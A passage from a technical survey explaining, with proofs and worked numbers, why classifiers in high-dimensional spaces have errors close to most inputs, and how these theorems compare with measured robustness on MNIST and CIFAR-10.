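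The same calculation gives the size of a cap, which is the part of the sphere above a certain height. On an ordinary sphere, a cap with 1% of the surface contains only the points above height 0.98. In 500 dimensions, a 1% cap extends from the pole down to height 2.33/√500, or 0.104, so its edge is close to the equator and therefore to most other points.

### The cap as the most distant error set

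A classifier's errors need not form a cap, but the isoperimetric inequality covers every other shape. Its familiar version is that a circle has the shortest perimeter of all shapes in the plane with a given area. Similarly, a cap has the smallest boundary of all sets on the sphere with a given share of the surface.

If a set on the sphere expands outwards at a steady speed, how fast it covers new surface depends on the length of its boundary. A cap has the shortest boundary of any set with the same area, so it grows most slowly. After expanding by any distance t, a set of another shape therefore covers at least as much of the sphere as a cap that started with the same area.

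Errors are therefore farthest from other points, on average, when they all lie in one cap. Suppose 1% of the 500-dimensional sphere is misclassified. If the errors form one cap, the average distance to the nearest error is 0.104. If they form two caps of 0.5% at opposite poles, each cap starts slightly farther from the equator, at 0.115, but only the distance to the nearer cap counts, so the average falls to 0.080.

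### The proof, step by step

Let E be any error set with a share μ(E) below one half, and let Eₜ be the set of points within distance t of an error.

1. Write the average distance in terms of the points that are still out of reach at each distance. The average of any quantity that cannot be negative is the integral of the probability that it exceeds t, so

   d(E) = ∫₀^∞ (1 − μ(Eₜ)) dt

2. Replace E with a cap C that has the same share of the sphere. By the isoperimetric inequality, μ(Eₜ) is at least μ(Cₜ) for every t. The integral for E is therefore no larger than the one for C, and d(E) ≤ d(C). From here on, the shape of the classifier's errors no longer matters.

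3. Find the edge of the cap. Write its height as a/√n, and the height of a random point as Z/√n. Z approximately follows a standard bell curve, so the share of points above the edge is 1 − Φ(a). This share has to equal μ(E), which gives a = Φ⁻¹(1 − μ(E)).

4. Find the distance from a point to the cap. The shortest route goes straight up towards the pole. Near the equator, the surface runs almost parallel to the axis, so the length of the route is nearly the difference in height, (a − Z)/√n. For a point already inside the cap, the distance is 0.

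5. Take the average. With φ(a) for the height of the bell curve at a, the average of max(a − Z, 0) is

   a + φ(a) − a·μ(E)

For a 1% error rate, a is 2.326 and the other two terms add only 0.003. Dropping them and dividing by √n gives Φ⁻¹(1 − μ(E))/√n, as claimed.

The first two steps are exact, and the approximations in the next two improve as n grows. The short formula works only for rare errors. If half of the sphere is misclassified, the short formula gives an average distance of 0, but the full expression in step 5 gives 0.4/√n, or 0.018 in 500 dimensions.

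The proof sketch in Gilmer and colleagues' appendix has two mistakes. It multiplies the distance in step 4 by √2, and it sets a to Φ⁻¹(μ(E)), which is negative when errors are rare. Neither mistake appears in the curve they compare with their networks. They also checked that curve by sampling a million points on the sphere and averaging their distances to actual caps. The averages closely matched the formula.

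### What the formula implies in 500 dimensions

| Error rate | Largest possible average distance to an error |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.104 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.138 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.166 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.191 |
| 1 in a million | 0.213 |

Greater accuracy increases the distance to the nearest error very little. Doubling that distance from 0.104 to 0.208 requires cutting the error rate from 1% to about 1.6 in a million, a factor of roughly 6,000. This is because the tail of a bell curve shrinks extremely fast, so moving the edge of the cap up slightly removes most of the cap.

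Keeping errors a given distance away also requires a much lower error rate as the number of dimensions grows. For the nearest error to be at least 0.1 away on average, a classifier's error rate can be at most about 1.3% in 500 dimensions and 4 in a million in 2,000 dimensions. In 5,000 dimensions, it must be less than 1 in a trillion.

Few points on the sphere are much farther from an error than average. At a 1% error rate, at least half of all points lie within 0.104 of an error and 99% lie within 0.208. The general reason, given in *Isoperimetric inequalities in high-dimensional convex sets* (Klartag, 2025), is that a quantity is close to its average almost everywhere on a high-dimensional sphere if moving a point by some distance can change the quantity by at most that distance. The distance to the nearest error meets this condition.

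Misclassified points also lie close to correctly classified ones, because most of a cap's surface is near its edge. When 1% of points are misclassified, the average distance from a misclassified point to the nearest correctly classified one is at most 0.015, whatever the shape of the error set. Gilmer and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples on the sphere are not a special class of input. Nearly every error found by random testing is also an adversarial example for some correctly classified point nearby, so a defence cannot recognise adversarial examples by a feature that ordinary errors lack.

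### How closely did trained networks follow the curve?

The theorem sets an upper limit. Real networks could have errors much closer than that, for example if their errors were scattered all over the sphere. To find out, Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks on the 500-dimensional task. They used three architectures:

- a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units
- the quadratic network with 1,000 hidden units
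- a ReLU network with eight hidden layers of 2,000 units and 29 million parameters in total

They trained each architecture on 1,000, 5,000, 10,000, 100,000 or unlimited points, with four runs for each combination. Several times during training, they estimated the error rate from a million random points and the average distance to the nearest error from attacks on 100 points that searched only on the sphere.

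The measured distances were always close to the largest possible value for the measured error rate. Some were slightly above it, because both measurements are noisy and the attack can miss the nearest error. The eight-layer network followed nearly the same curve as the much simpler quadratic one.

In this range, the networks' errors were about as far from typical points as their error rate allowed. Changing the architecture or training method could not have moved them much farther away without also making them rarer. For this task, Gilmer and colleagues had therefore turned the question of why errors lie so close to typical points into the question of why any errors remain.

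The fit covers only networks with measurable error rates. Networks trained on 10,000 or more points eventually made too few errors to detect with a million test points, so the comparison leaves them out. The very accurate ReLU network from the main experiment lies clearly below the curve. With an error rate below 1.5 in 10 million, its errors could have been at least 0.229 away on average, but the attack found them at 0.18. The quadratic network with 250 coefficients wrong in each direction is even further from its limit. Its errors are about 0.37 away, while a cap of the same size would allow about 0.54. At very low error rates, the shape of the error set matters as well as its size, and the theorem does not determine the shape.

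### From the sphere to any concentrated space

Measure concentrates in many spaces besides the sphere. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* proves a similar result for all of them, without using an isoperimetric inequality. It uses a concentration function, α(b), which is the largest share of inputs that can be farther than b from a set holding at least half of the probability. In a concentrated space, α(b) is tiny even when b is small.

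The theorem covers any classifier whose error rate is greater than α(b). Suppose that at most half of all inputs lie within b of an error. The remaining inputs, S, are all farther than b from every error. Since S makes up at least half of all inputs, at most a share α(b) of inputs lie farther than b from S. The error rate is greater than α(b), so at least one error must lie within b of a point in S, which contradicts the definition of S. So more than half of all inputs lie within b of an error.

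Those inputs now have more than half of the probability, so concentration applies again. A further change of b₂ reaches all but a share α(b₂) of the inputs.

This general two-step argument loses little precision on the sphere, where α(b) is at most √(π/8) · exp(−(n − 1)b²/2). *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) uses this bound for its own theorem, and *High-Dimensional Measures and Geometry* (Andrews, 2010) derives a bound of the same form by slicing a cap into thin layers. With n = 500 and a 1% error rate, the argument guarantees that half of all points lie within 0.13 of an error and 99% within 0.26. The isoperimetric inequality gives distances of 0.104 and 0.208.

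The argument covers bell-curve distributions in n dimensions, points spread evenly through a cube or ball, random permutations, and any inputs with independent coordinates. In the last case, distance is the number of coordinates the attacker changes. For a classifier with a 1% error rate and inputs of 10,000 independent coordinates, changing at most 304 coordinates can turn 99% of inputs into errors. That is 3% of the coordinates, and the share falls to 0.3% for a million coordinates. Independence is a strong assumption, since neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values.

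*Limitations of Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2018) covers another broad family of distributions and gives explicit constants. The distributions must satisfy Talagrand's transportation-cost inequality, which limits how far probability must move to turn one distribution into another, in terms of how different the two are. A number σ describes the natural noise within a class. Once the perturbation size exceeds σ√(2 log(1/error rate)), robust accuracy falls rapidly towards zero. Bell curves and spheres meet the condition, as does any distribution made by passing one of these through a sufficiently smooth function. For the 500-dimensional sphere with a 1% error rate, Dohmatob's formula gives an upper bound of 0.19 on the average distance to an error. This bound is nearly twice the value from the cap, but it doesn't rely on a bell-curve approximation.

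These results set no limit on a classifier that makes no errors, because its error set has probability zero and the formulas then allow an infinite distance to it. This agrees with the experiment, in which one quadratic network learned a perfect rule.

### Theorems that cover perfect classifiers

Shafahi and colleagues, and separately Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, based their arguments on the regions that a classifier assigns to each label, so the arguments apply even if the classifier makes no errors. In a concentrated space, if no label covers more than half of the inputs, most inputs lie close to an input that the classifier labels differently.

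Shafahi and colleagues prove this first for classes that lie on the same sphere. Take a class c to which the classifier assigns at most half of the sphere, and let V_c be the highest density of the class compared with an even spread over the whole sphere. A random point from class c is then either misclassified or within ε of a point with a different label, with probability at least

1 − V_c · √(π/8) · exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2)

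Distance here is along the surface, which for small ε is almost the same as straight-line distance. The proof starts with the points not labelled c. They cover at least half of the sphere, so the points within ε of them cover nearly all of it. The safe points of class c must lie in what is left. The class can be at most V_c times as dense there as a uniform distribution, which gives the formula.

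Suppose that n = 500, ε = 0.2 and there are two classes, each spread evenly over its own half of the sphere. Each class is twice as dense on its half as an even spread over the whole sphere, so V_c = 2. The share of safe points is at most

2 × 0.627 × exp(−499 × 0.04/2) ≈ 0.00006

All but about 6 in 100,000 points of the class are therefore misclassified or within 0.2 of a differently labelled point. A perfect classifier does no better, because its boundary is the true equator between the classes and only about 7 in a million points are farther than 0.2 from it.

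A point moved across the equator belongs to the other class, and the perfect classifier labels it correctly. The move still counts as a successful attack because the theorem uses the corrupted-instance definition, which compares the classifier's label for the moved point with the original point's label.

For the cube, where every coordinate lies between 0 and 1, Shafahi and colleagues obtain a similar result. With U_c for the highest density of class c, the share of safe points under an ℓ2 limit is at most

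U_c · exp(−2πε²) / (2πε)

This formula does not contain n, but the cube gets larger as n grows. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and in that many dimensions two random points in the cube are about 22.6 apart. If each of two classes fills half of the cube evenly, all but about 6 in 10,000 points are misclassified or lie within a distance of 1 of a differently labelled point.

The result is much weaker for the ℓ∞ norm, which experiments on photographs often use. For the same two classes and ε = 8/255, the sharper version of the theorem covers only about 6% of points. With 1,000 equal classes, each spread evenly over its share of the cube, it covers just under a quarter. Shafahi and colleagues note that some sets nearly reach the ℓ∞ bound, so a better proof could not improve it much.

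These limits do not always apply. If a class occupies only a tiny part of the cube, U_c can be so large that the theorem guarantees nothing. A classifier can also escape the limits by answering "don't know" for most of the cube, which leaves only small regions with ordinary labels. An attacker could still push an image into the "don't know" region and make the classifier useless on that image.

*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) assumes that a generator turns a list z of d independent standard normal numbers into an image g(z). It also assumes that the generator is smooth, meaning that moving z by some distance changes the image by at most L times that distance. Any classifier of images therefore also divides the space of lists into classes. Among sets of equal probability in that space, those with a flat boundary grow most slowly when expanded by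 a fixed distance. So if a set has probability Φ(a), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, the points within distance t of it have a total probability of at least Φ(a + t).

If no label covers more than half of the images, the share of images whose label changes within a distance η is therefore at least

1 − √(π/2) · exp(−η²/(2L²))

For η = 2L, this is 83%. This formula has no term for dimension either. But if the images are scaled to a typical length of about √d and L = 1, a change of 2L is about 20% of an image's length for d = 100 and only 2% for d = 10,000.

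More classes bring the boundaries closer. With two equally common classes, the theorem guarantees that half of the images lie within 0.67L of a point that the classifier labels differently. With 1,000 such classes, that distance falls to 0.20L. The proof uses only the classifier's labels, not the true ones, so it also applies to a perfect classifier, whose changes of label would be correct.

| Theorem | Assumption about the data | Assumption about the classifier | Point that lies nearby |
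|---|---|---|---|
| Gilmer and colleagues | Even spread over a sphere | Makes some errors | A real error |
| *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* | Any concentrated space | Error rate above α(b) | A real error |
| Dohmatob | Each class meets Talagrand's inequality | Makes some errors on the class | A point with a label other than the class's |
| Shafahi and colleagues | Classes not too dense on a sphere or cube | Gives the class at most half of the space | A point with another label, possibly correct |
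| Fawzi and colleagues | Smooth generator with bell-curve inputs | No label covers more than half of the data | A point with another label, possibly correct |

In the task with two concentric spheres, a perfect classifier gives every point of the inner sphere the same label, so no boundary crosses that sphere. The theorem of Gilmer and colleagues does not apply because there are no errors, and the one from Shafahi and colleagues does not apply because one label covers the whole sphere. Concentration alone does not create adversarial examples, because it brings a set close to most points only if that set already has some probability.

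### Finding errors, transfer and human vision

The proofs establish that a nearby error exists but do not show how to reach it. If the errors form a single cap, an attacker only has to move towards its pole, but the theorems also cover error sets with no simple shape. Gilmer and colleagues point out that finding the nearest error is NP-hard in general, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case.

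*Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) closed part of this gap by proving that an attacker can find errors in polynomial time, so the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of coordinates. The proof builds on an earlier result for inputs with independent coordinates, and it allows the error rate to shrink as the number of coordinates grows, as long as it doesn't shrink too fast. The result falls far short of explaining why a single gradient step is often enough to fool real networks.

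A point can be close to an error of every classifier without the same change fooling them all. Suppose that two networks each misclassify a 1% cap of the 500-dimensional sphere and that the poles of the caps are at right angles. A typical point is 0.104 from an error of each network. Moving it into the first cap barely changes its distance from the second, so the resulting adversarial example fools only the first network. To fool both, the attacker must move the point towards both poles at once, a change of about 0.15.

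Fawzi and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the share of images for which one small change alters two classifiers' answers. If the classifiers disagree on at most a share δ of the data, this bound is only 2δ lower than the bound for a single classifier. For two classifiers with error rates of 1%, δ is at most 2%, so a shared change of at most 2L exists for at least 79% of images, provided that no label covers more than 48% of them. But the theorem does not imply that an attacker who can study only one of the networks will find the shared change, as happens when adversarial examples transfer in experiments. It also does not imply that the two new answers are wrong.

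Fawzi and colleagues accept that their theorem would apply to people too. If a smooth generator with many random inputs produced natural photographs, small changes would alter what people see, because the theorem holds for any way of sorting photographs into classes that are not too unequal. If people do resist small changes, the distribution of natural photographs cannot be both that smooth and that high-dimensional.

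## Do the high-dimensional theorems apply to real images?

The theorems so far concern distributions that can be defined mathematically, such as the uniform distribution over a sphere or a cube. For real images, researchers have to test the theorems on samples. Gilmer and colleagues ran an early test on the handwritten digits of MNIST and found that their result does not apply directly.

### An error set far from most digits

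On a high-dimensional sphere, every set that holds 1% of the points lies close to most of the others. A single set that holds 1% of the MNIST digits and lies far from the rest would rule out an equally strict limit for MNIST. Gilmer and colleagues looked for such a set among half-spaces. A half-space is everything on one side of a flat boundary, and the caps in the sphere theorem are the parts of the sphere that lie in a half-space.

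The distance from a half-space to most of the data depends on how much the data vary perpendicular to its boundary. If the data follow a bell curve with standard deviation s in that direction, a half-space holding 1% of them is about 2.33s from a typical point. On a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, s is 1/√n in every direction, so the distance shrinks as n grows. MNIST digits vary a lot in a few directions and very little in most others. The researchers found the direction of greatest variation, placed the boundary perpendicular to it, and moved the boundary until 1% of the training images lay beyond it. They then measured the distances from the test images to this half-space.

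| Error set on MNIST | Share of images in the set | Average ℓ2 distance to the set |
|---|---|---|
| Half-space in the direction of greatest variation | 1% | 6.59 |
| Half-space in a direction with little variation | 0.01% | 0.084 |
| Errors of an ordinary network | 0.7% | 1.3 |
| Errors of the network that Mądry and colleagues trained on adversarial examples | 1.4% | 5.0 |

Any limit on the average distance to the nearest error that is based only on the error rate must allow a distance of at least 6.59 at a 1% error rate. The ordinary network has an error rate below 1%, yet its errors are only a fifth as far away. On the sphere, by contrast, most networks had errors about as far away as their error rate allowed.

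The network trained on adversarial examples makes twice as many errors as the ordinary network, but its errors are almost four times as far from a typical digit. Gilmer and colleagues expected the true distance to be somewhat below 5.0, because an attack can miss the nearest error. Even so, this comparison also shows that the error rate on MNIST doesn't determine how close the errors are.

### Estimating the limit from samples

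Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, turned this single example into a general method. They asked how little an error set can grow when an attacker may change each input by up to ε:

h(α, ε) = the smallest possible share of inputs within ε of an error set E, among all sets E with probability at least α

Under the error-region definition of an adversarial example, a classifier with an error rate of at least α cannot have a robust accuracy above 1 − h(α, ε). This maximum is the intrinsic robustness of the data.

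The researchers had only a sample from the distribution and could not search every possible set, so they restricted the search to sets with simple shapes. Without this restriction, the search could pick out 1% of the training images as isolated points. These would be 1% of the sample but almost none of the real distribution, because new images would almost never coincide with them. When the researchers tried sets defined by a neural network, the results on training images did not carry over to test images.

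For the ℓ∞ norm, Mahloujifar and colleagues considered error sets made up of everything outside a collection of boxes. An error in a crowded region is close to many images, so a good error set should avoid these regions. Their algorithm finds the images with the closest neighbours, groups them into clusters and draws a box around each cluster. They proved that the best set of this shape approaches the true optimum as the number of boxes and the sample size grow together at suitable rates, but the algorithm might still miss the best set of boxes.

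Apart from sampling error, any set the search finds proves that errors can be at least that well isolated. A poor search therefore underestimates intrinsic robustness. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, the search found a set containing 5.94% of the test images, and 18.13% of the images were in the set or within ε of it. Intrinsic robustness at an error rate of about 6% is therefore at least about 82%.

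### Why half-spaces give a better estimate

Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, replaced the boxes with half-spaces, which are the best possible error sets for Gaussian data in several important cases. If the data vary more in some directions than in others and the attacker's changes are limited in the ℓ2 norm, the best half-space has its boundary perpendicular to the direction of greatest variation, as in the MNIST test. If the data vary equally in all directions and the limit is in the ℓ∞ norm, the best half-space depends on a single coordinate.

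The ℓ∞ case follows from the distance formula. Suppose that the error set is every input x with w · x + b ≤ 0. The ℓ∞ distance from any other input to this set is

(w · x + b) / (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

The denominator in the distance to a linear boundary is the sum of the absolute weights, as in Goodfellow and colleagues' linear argument, so a rule that uses only one pixel is the hardest to attack. If a classifier is wrong only when one particular pixel is almost white, an attacker who may change each value by 8/255 can cause an error only when that pixel is already within about 3% of its range from the threshold. The classifier's errors would be very hard to reach from most images, although no sensible training method would produce it.

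Prescott and colleagues look for directions in which the data vary a lot and the sum of absolute weights is small. They start from the principal components, the directions of greatest variation, and raise the weights to various powers to favour the largest ones. The method also needs fewer samples than the boxes do, because a half-space is a simple shape.

They checked both methods on 784-dimensional Gaussian data, for which they could calculate the correct answer. If each coordinate can change by up to one standard deviation, a set that holds 5% of the data must grow to at least 25.95%. The half-space search found a set that grew to 26.37%, while the best set from the box method grew to 89.75%. For sets that hold half of the data, the correct answer is 84.13%. The half-space search came to 84.18%, and every set from the box method grew to cover all of the data.

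On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the half-space search found a set that contains 5.22% of the test images and only 6.28% when expanded by ε. This raises the estimated intrinsic robustness from about 82% to above 93%. The estimate cannot exceed 95%, because the calculation assumes an error rate of at least 5%.

Trained networks are far below this level. In April 2026, the best entry on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of attack-resistant classifiers, had a clean accuracy of 93.68% and a robust accuracy of 73.71%. The robust accuracy may fall, as a stronger attack has already cut that of the second entry, MeanSparse, from 75.28% to 73.10%.

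| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm | Errors on clean images | Errors under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Set found with boxes | 5.94% | 18.13% |
| Set found with half-spaces | 5.22% | 6.28% |
| Network of Mądry and colleagues | 12.70% | 52.96% |
| Best RobustBench entry | 6.32% | 26.29% |

The best network loses 20 percentage points of accuracy under attack. At a similar error rate, concentration of measure accounts for a loss of at most about one point. This gap is strong evidence against the idea that CIFAR-10 networks are fragile simply because they make some errors in a high-dimensional space.

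The result does not prove that anyone can train a network with 93% robust accuracy. The classifier behind that figure labels images correctly outside the half-space and incorrectly inside it, so building it would require knowing the true label of every image. Prescott and colleagues accept that there may be no learning method that can find such a classifier.

### Which errors do networks make?

The half-space estimate allows errors on any image, including clear pictures of cats and trucks that a good network would be unlikely to get wrong. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) tested a more realistic assumption and found that the best classifiers' errors were mostly on inputs with high label uncertainty, meaning that the right label is unclear.

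The researchers therefore searched only for error sets with high label uncertainty. A narrower search cannot find a better set, so the intrinsic robustness cannot rise. This narrows the gap between the estimated limit and the performance of trained networks. The paper concludes that the new estimates are more accurate, and suggests that a classifier could become more accurate and more robust by declining to answer when the label is uncertain.

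However, the new limit applies only to classifiers whose errors fall on ambiguous images. Part of the explanation therefore shifts from the distribution of the images to the kinds of errors that networks learn to make.

### Robust classes must occupy a tiny volume

The estimates above test theorems about classifiers that make errors. Shafahi and colleagues' theorem for the cube also covers perfect classifiers, but it assumes that no class is too dense anywhere. In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) asked what must be true of the data if a robust classifier exists.

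"Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable" (Pal et al., 2023) shows that a classifier can have low error under attack only if at least one class has nearly all of its probability in a tiny part of the space. The paper calls such a class "concentrated", but "localised" is clearer, because concentration of measure is a different property. Formally, a class is localised if some set S holds at least a share 1 − δ of its probability and has a volume of at most C · exp(−nε). Here n is the dimension of the input space, δ is the classifier's error rate under attack, ε is the ℓ2 perturbation size and C is the volume of the region that the classifier assigns to the class. Inputs are scaled to lie in a ball of radius 1.

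The proof has three steps.

1. If the classifier's error rate under attack is at most δ, there is at least one class for which the rate is no higher than that. Call the region with this label A.
2. Let S be the points in A that are more than ε from any other label. Only these points are safe from attack, so S holds at least a share 1 − δ of the class.
3. S is what remains of A after the attacker has removed a layer of thickness ε. In high dimensions, nearly all of a region's volume is close to its surface, so S has very little volume. The Brunn–Minkowski inequality, a theorem about the volumes of sets and their expansions, proves this for every shape.

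In n dimensions, shrinking a ball's radius by 1% leaves 0.99ⁿ of its volume, which is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ for the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image. If every class is equally common, every class must be concentrated in a small set, though possibly with a larger share of its points outside that set. The theorem can mean little when the classes are unbalanced. If 95% of the images show dogs, a classifier that always answers "dog" is quite robust, and the region A is then the whole space.

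Two classes might occupy the same tiny set, so localisation alone is not enough for robustness. Pal and colleagues therefore add a separation condition, which requires each class to have at most a share γ of its probability within 2ε of the small sets that hold the other classes. A classifier can then give each small set and its surroundings the right label, with an error rate under attack of at most δ + γ. The proof does not include a general method for learning such a classifier from data.

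One of their examples shows how Shafahi and colleagues' limit can be uninformative for localised data. All the points of class 1 lie within 0.1 of a fixed point P on a sphere, with every distance from P up to 0.1 equally likely. Class 2 covers the rest of the sphere evenly. In high dimensions, almost all of the area within 0.1 of P is near the rim, so for every distance to be equally likely, the density of class 1 must grow without bound towards P. This is why the limit guarantees nothing here. A flat boundary at distance 0.1 from P classifies every point correctly, and with ε = 0.01 an attacker can push only about 10% of class 1 and almost none of class 2 across it.

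People recognise photographs despite small changes, so Pal and colleagues suggest that natural images are localised. If they are, theorems that assume widely spread classes don't apply to them. The concentric spheres show why this does not settle the matter for classifiers with errors. Each sphere is a surface with zero volume, and the two are well separated, so a robust classifier exists. A classifier that misclassifies 1% of the inner sphere still has errors close to most of its points. Localisation makes a robust rule possible but doesn't move the errors of an imperfect rule farther away. (How low-dimensional data affect the position of those errors is the subject of the next section.)

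### Does higher resolution make attacks easier?

If high dimension itself caused adversarial examples, larger images should be easier to attack. Shafahi and colleagues tested this by replacing each pixel in MNIST digits with a b × b block of identical pixels, which adds dimensions but no information. With ordinary training, networks for the larger images were far easier to fool.

They then proved that enlarging the digits doesn't change how robust a classifier can be relative to the length of the image. If every possible classifier of the original digits is vulnerable to changes of ℓ2 length ε on a certain share of images, then every classifier of the enlarged digits is vulnerable to changes of length bε on at least that share, and the reverse also holds. The enlarged images are also b times as long, so the change is the same fraction of the image's length. A classifier of the enlarged digits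 can match the relative robustness of a classifier of the originals by averaging each block back into one pixel, which reduces any change to at most 1/b of its length.

The change needed to fool networks trained on adversarial examples doubled each time the image width doubled, from 28 to 56 to 112 pixels, as the theorem predicts. The ordinary networks' extra vulnerability therefore came from their training.

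Shafahi and colleagues also compared enlarged digits with CIFAR-10 photographs, which have nearly the same number of dimensions (3,136 and 3,072). The CIFAR-10 networks were much easier to fool, with or without adversarial training, so the researchers concluded that the data distribution matters more than the number of dimensions. They suspected that the fundamental limit on robustness is lower for photographs, because photographs are more varied than digits and spread over more of the space. Later estimates of intrinsic robustness count against that suspicion. For changes of up to ε = 8/255, which should not alter what a photograph shows, the estimated limit for CIFAR-10 is far above what any network has achieved. The variety of photographs may still make a robust rule harder to learn.

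Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, criticised the enlarged digits as too simple to be conclusive. They started from large images and shrank them to widths of 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels, so the larger versions contained real extra detail. The three tasks were recognising vegetable seeds, recognising dishes of food, and identifying which of ten image generators had made a picture. They trained 192 networks, using four network designs and four training or defence methods.

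They first checked whether the image classes are localised, by fitting a box around each class along its principal components. For the vegetable seeds, the average box at a width of 32 pixels had the same volume as a cube with sides of about 0.45, where pixel values run from 0 to 1. At 96 pixels, the equivalent sides were about 0.05. For classes this dense, Shafahi and colleagues' formula gives a probability below zero, which is uninformative.

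This measurement is rough because the researchers had only 300 original images per class of seeds and made about 100 altered copies of each to fill out the box. The box around all the seed images together was also tiny, with equivalent sides of about 0.10 at the same width, so much of the localisation is common to all the images and does not separate the classes.

Attacks nevertheless became easier as the resolution rose. The researchers measured the mean squared change per pixel value that was enough to fool the most robust network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. As image width rose from 64 to 400 pixels, this amount fell by a factor of about 6 for the food images and more than 20 for the generated images.

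The result depends on how the change is measured. Because the larger images have 39 times as many values, the total ℓ2 length of the change rose from about 2.0 to 5.2 for food and from about 0.9 to 1.2 for generated pictures. It would have had to rise by a factor of 6.25 to grow in proportion to the image's width, as it does in the theorem about enlarged digits.

The two sets of results are compatible. Shafahi and colleagues' theorem is about the best possible classifier of enlarged images, while the 2026 study measured particular trained networks on images with added detail. Ordinary networks became easier to fool at higher resolution in both cases. The main difference is that adversarial training offset this effect on the digits but not on the photographs.

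An argument like the one for enlarged digits suggests that higher resolution does not make this decline unavoidable. A classifier of large photographs could average them down to a width of 64 pixels and then apply a low-resolution network. Averaging never increases the mean squared change, so by that measure this classifier would be at least as hard to fool as the low-resolution network, though it would lose the accuracy that fine detail provides. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the trend comes from the data's geometry or from the design of the networks, but the averaging argument suggests that it comes from what networks do with the extra detail.

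### Errors under random noise

A close relative of the sphere theorem applies to real photographs. Gilmer and colleagues had noticed that good image networks make many errors on pictures with heavy random noise added, and they suspected a connection with adversarial examples. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) worked out that connection in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. They start from one photograph, add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each pixel value, and assume that the noise does not change the true label.

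Suppose that the decision boundary near the photograph is flat and lies at a distance d. The part of the noise that points straight at it follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, however many dimensions there are. The error rate in noise, μ, is therefore Φ(−d/σ), which gives

d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

For example, if σ = 0.1 and the network misclassifies 1% of the noisy pictures, the nearest error is 0.1 × 2.33, or about 0.23, from the clean picture. In the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10, a typical noisy picture is much farther away, at 0.1 × √3,072, or about 5.54. A 1% error rate at that distance therefore implies an error more than 20 times closer. In three dimensions, a typical noisy picture would be only 0.17 away, so the nearest error would be farther from the clean picture than most noisy ones are.

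The boundary of a real network is not flat, so Ford and colleagues measured how well the formula works. For each test image, they found the noise level that gave the network a 1% error rate and used PGD to search for the nearest error. They tested CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks trained normally or on noisy images, and a CIFAR-10 network trained adversarially. Most images were close to the predicted line. Training on noise and adversarial training both increased the distance to the nearest error and the amount of noise the network could tolerate, though training on noise did more for noise tolerance and adversarial training did more for distance. The adversarially trained network departed most from the line, with errors farther away than predicted.

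Ford and colleagues also derived a bound that holds for any shape of boundary. The noisy versions of a single photograph have an exactly known distribution, so an isoperimetric inequality applies to them. If a classifier misclassifies a share μ of these versions, where μ is below one half, the median distance from a noisy version to the nearest error is at most −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ). The median equals this bound when the errors form a half-space. This is the sphere theorem with noisy versions of a real image in place of points on the sphere.

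The five networks they tested were already close to this limit. On MNIST, errors could have been much farther away at the same error rate, but on the noisy photographs they could have been only slightly farther. To keep the median distance to the nearest error at 0.5 with σ = 0.1, a network could misclassify at most about 3 in 10 million noisy photographs.

However, the theorem applies to noisy pictures and guarantees nothing about the clean original. A classifier could err only on the 1% of noisy pictures farthest from the original. With σ = 0.1 on CIFAR-10, the nearest error would then be about 5.7 from the clean picture, although most noisy pictures would be within 0.2 of an error. For clean photographs, the link between noise and adversarial examples therefore depends on the measurements and on decision boundaries being roughly flat.

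For a single image, the distance to the nearest error can also differ greatly from the prediction. With noise of σ = 0.08, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy versions of a panda photograph "miniature poodle". The formula predicts that the nearest "miniature poodle" error is at a distance of 0.246, and an attack found one at 0.189. When the attack could aim for any wrong label, it found an error at 0.024, which the network labelled "indri", a kind of lemur.

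The formula also uses the error rate in noise as an input and doesn't explain it. Ford and colleagues point out that networks handle noisy images distinctly worse than people do. If errors in noise account for nearby adversarial errors, a full explanation must still include why training leaves networks making so many more errors in noise than people do.

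## Do adversarial examples lie on or off the natural data?

Natural photographs fill very little of the space of possible images, so almost any small change to a photograph's pixels, such as adding random noise, produces an image that no camera would be likely to take. Natural inputs lie on or near a set that researchers call the data manifold. One popular explanation of adversarial examples is that a network works well on the manifold but fails just outside it, where it had no training examples. If so, a network could classify every natural photograph correctly and still misclassify images very close to each one.

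The number of directions that lead off the manifold depends on its codimension, which is the dimension of the whole space minus that of the manifold. A line on a sheet of paper has codimension 1, so a point can leave it only to one side or the other. The same line in a room has codimension 2, and a point can leave it in a full circle of directions. In the 3,072-dimensional space of CIFAR-10 images, the line would have codimension 3,071.

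Natural images vary mostly in a small number of directions compared with their number of pixel values. In *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) found that 98 directions account for 90% of the variance of CIFAR-10 and 216 directions account for 95%. A random change to an image has only about 7% of its squared length in those 216 directions, and the rest is in directions where natural images hardly vary.

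### Boundary tilting

A classifier's accuracy depends little on how its boundary runs through those directions. In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) argued that linearity alone could not be the cause, and based their explanation on the boundary's freedom to tilt in those directions.

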